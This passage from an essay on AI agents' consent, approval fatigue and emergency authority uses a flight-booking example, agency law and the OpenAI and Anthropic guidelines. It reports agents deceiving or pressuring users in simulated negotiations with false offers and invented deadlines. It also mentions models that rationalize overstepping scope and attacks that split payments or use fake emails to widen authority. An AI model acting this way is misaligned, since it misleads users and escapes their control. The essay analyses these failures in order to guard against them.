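Most of the improvement came from adding facts. After adjustment, unsafe approvals differed by 7.9 percentage points between the last two designs, but this could be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Better requests took about twice as long to judge as the short description, and participants found them more demanding. A fuller request therefore raises *c* in the formula, which is worthwhile for a $610 ticket but not for a box of pens.

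When an agent asks for consent, the facts it gives also have to be true. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. When an agent could consult its user, it misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of games. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, though the game had no time limit. Agents still misled or pressured users who sent only neutral stock replies, and this behaviour did not correlate with better deals. One language model played the users and another identified the misconduct, so the exact rate with real people is uncertain.

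An invented deadline is especially harmful in a message asking Ana to consent again, because it gives her a reason to decide without thinking. Ordinary code should fill in the price, deadline and terms from the airline's data, and the model should write only the sentences around them.

### When people approve without looking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so the figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. In a more worrying experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

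An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. The check also screened for dangerous commands, which is a different task from detecting that a conference has moved online.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports from outside the laboratory and finds that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Yan's participants likewise approved most of the overreaching actions that their own "ask" rules referred to them.

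People do examine some requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed. A plan gives them more to judge than the typical prompt, which is a single line with a raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People may also reject a plan because they want a better one, so the rejection rate doesn't measure attention alone.

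Inattention changes the decision rule. Let *q* be the chance that Ana reads a request carefully, and suppose that otherwise she just approves it. A question then prevents only part of the loss, and asking is better than buying when

*pL*[1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)] > *c* + (1 − *p*)*dV*

With the earlier figures and a 10% chance of refusal, *q* has to be above 57% for the question to be worth asking. It would not be worth asking if Ana were as inattentive as the coding testers. She is probably more attentive, since she might get one message a week about a trip she cares about. But if the assistant also asks about seats, meals and newsletters, *q* will fall, and her yes to the important question will be weaker evidence that she agrees. The assistant should drop the unimportant questions, but it must still ask any question that her limits require, even if she is inattentive.

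A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes that each prompt makes users more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Under that assumption, cutting prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. Attackers who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when there was no limit on the total, because no single piece triggered a prompt.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the burden of asking too much. Eight models handled customer-service tasks with simulated users who gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the models asked 2.84 questions per session. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention used by 36–73%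 and kept 86–94% of the task-completion score.

So agents can often manage with fewer questions, though there is a tradeoff. The study also exempted confirmations required by the service's policy, which are closer to re-consent than a question about shoe size is. Zhang and colleagues' agents carried on without an answer once they had used up their questions. That may be acceptable when an agent is choosing a product, but one that needs Ana's permission has to wait for it, even if it has already asked three other questions that day.

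The timing of a question also affects how disruptive it is. Research cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. If the fare will hold until evening, the assistant can wait until Ana's meeting ends to ask her.

### When the principal can't be reached

Suppose Ana is on a twelve-hour flight with no internet connection. Agency law has long allowed agents some extra power when they cannot reach the principal. Under section 47 of the 1958 American restatement, an agent could do what it reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its care. This applied only if the situation was unforeseen, the principal's instructions did not cover it, and contacting the principal was impracticable.

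English law has a similar doctrine, *agency of necessity*, which also requires the agent to act reasonably and in good faith for the principal's benefit. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived by train and nobody collected it, so the railway put it in a livery stable, and the owner had to pay the stable's charges. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes, which began to rot, and the railway sold them locally. The railway had to compensate the owner because it could have asked him first.

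These conditions are similar to the ones for extending an operation, and just as narrow. A fare that is about to rise doesn't meet them. Ana would miss a good price, but she owns nothing yet for the assistant to protect. The case for acting is stronger if she already has a ticket, the airline cancels the flight, and its offer of a free replacement expires in an hour. Accepting the replacement protects what she has paid for, especially if she can change it again later.

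A holding step keeps an option open without making the final decision. The assistant might reserve a refundable seat or ask the airline to hold the fare for a day. Given the figures for the $455 fare and a 10% chance of refusal, removing the risk of losing the fare is worth up to $27 to Ana, so a $15 hold would be worth paying for.

But the assistant still needs permission to make a good purchase. Ana's record rules out extras, including a $15 fee, and doesn't allow the assistant to buy if she doesn't reply. She could add a line: "If you can't reach me, you may reserve a refundable seat for up to $480, but cancel it before the refund deadline." The cancellation instruction is essential because a refundable booking becomes an ordinary purchase if nobody cancels it in time. The reservation may also tie up money on her card, which could matter more to her than the seat.

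In other tasks, stopping can cause harm. Suppose an agent runs a small shop's website, and an attack is adding $200 an hour to the hosting bill while the owner sleeps. The agent should pause the affected service if that is safe, but it should not move the shop to a new host. It should take the smallest step that prevents the loss, keep trying to reach the owner, and report what it did. A developer would do better to get the owner's permission for such steps in advance than to let the model decide during the task that it faces an emergency.

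### Can a change widen authority?

The changes discussed so far have narrowed what the assistant may do, but some changes seem to widen it. When Ana's employer confirms her leave, the assistant may buy a ticket that it could not buy the day before. When the fare drops from $610 to $470, the purchase is allowed again.

In both cases Ana had already given permission, and the new fact only met its conditions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly distinguishes information that helps an agent decide from information that gives it authority. An agent can use a trusted directory to find the address of a recipient the user has approved, but it can't treat a document it happens to read as approval for another recipient.

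The assistant can decide whether to proceed by looking for something Ana said that covers the act, given the new fact. Her limit of "up to $480" covers a price of $470. Nothing she said covers a hotel, even if booking one looks sensible after the airline moves the flight to the evening before. The same principle applies when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-designed system as one in which authority can only stay the same or shrink at each step.

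Security is another reason for the rule. If new information alone could widen the assistant's authority, anyone who can send it information could widen that authority. A fake email saying that the conference now requires a $900 deposit would be enough to get $900. False information can also narrow the assistant's authority, since a rival could stop the booking by telling it that the event has been cancelled. But in that case the assistant would ask Ana, who can check whether the event is still on.

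Emergency authority is the real exception, because it can cover an act the principal may never have considered. The law limits it to preventing loss and excludes opportunities for profit, however large. If an agent finds a bargain while Ana is on a flight, it can save the link for her, but it can't rely on emergency authority to buy the item.

In long tasks, the rule may soon leave the agent with little to do, because each change may remove part of an approval and only a new answer restores it. This is a good reason to renew the approval in one message that covers all the changes so far, but it hardly justifies letting the agent expand the approval itself.

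### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a clear scope before the agent acts. The scope covers the agent's sub-goals, acceptable side effects such as spending, and when to pause. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms the dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for booking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that it added these principles in September 2025 and mention no change to them in later updates up to August 2026.

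The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers the same ground but relies more on judgement:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scope | Keep strictly to it, even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest | Stay within what the principals asked for and authorised; avoid high-stakes actions that they have forbidden or would forbid if asked |
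| Earlier approvals | Each scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one | If an agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, treat it as a report that someone approved; check approvals of consequential actions |
| Pausing | Pause where the scope requires it; ask before costly actions if an instruction seems out of line with the user's intent | Look for ways to ask without halting all work; a pause is most likely to be worth its cost just before a destructive action |

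For a delayed purchase, OpenAI's time limit is the more useful safeguard, for the same reasons as the expiry date in Ana's record. Anthropic's phrase about what principals would forbid if asked is closer to the test in agency law. It covers the conference that moves online on the second day of a seven-day approval, before any limit has run out. OpenAI's instruction to ask when a request no longer fits the user's intent can also cover that case, but the record OpenAI suggests has fields for tools, time, cost and constraints, and premises could go only in a free-text field.

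The two also differ on emergencies. OpenAI allows no exceptions to the agreed scope, so an agent following its rule would need advance permission to pause the shop's website. This is stricter than the law on human agents, but probably wise for now, given how readily some models have rationalized going ahead.

OpenAI also warns that too narrow a scope would lead users to confirm everything automatically, and it acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document. Published rules like these are better evidence of what a company intends than of what its agents do, so developers still have to test whether an agent stops when its time limit expires.

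### Paternalism and blind obedience

When an agent keeps asking for confirmation, users can fairly complain that it thinks it knows better than they do. But an agent that never asks will eventually make a mistake, such as buying a plane ticket for a conference that has moved online, and users can fairly complain about that too.

As with the cabman and his passenger, asking Ana leaves the decision with her, provided the assistant accepts her answer. The question can still be paternalistic if it makes only one option look sensible. OpenAI tells its models that they may push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision. This guidance is about right for a purchase that affects only Ana.

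Blind obedience is the worse mistake when the purchase cannot be undone and the assistant knows something Ana may not, for example because she hasn't read the organisers' email yet.

The complaint about paternalism gets stronger as the number of tasks grows. Forty questions a day at $3 each would cost Ana $120 a day, more than many of the mistakes they prevent. A developer who thinks about one purchase at a time will easily miss how these costs add up.

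Ana should therefore help set the numbers. If she hates interruptions and would pay $30 to avoid one, the assistant should buy the $455 ticket without asking unless the chance that she would refuse is above about 12%, provided the purchase is within her limits and the assistant reasonably believes she would agree. The company that earns a commission on the booking has a motive to set her figure high, so the default should be low and visible to her.
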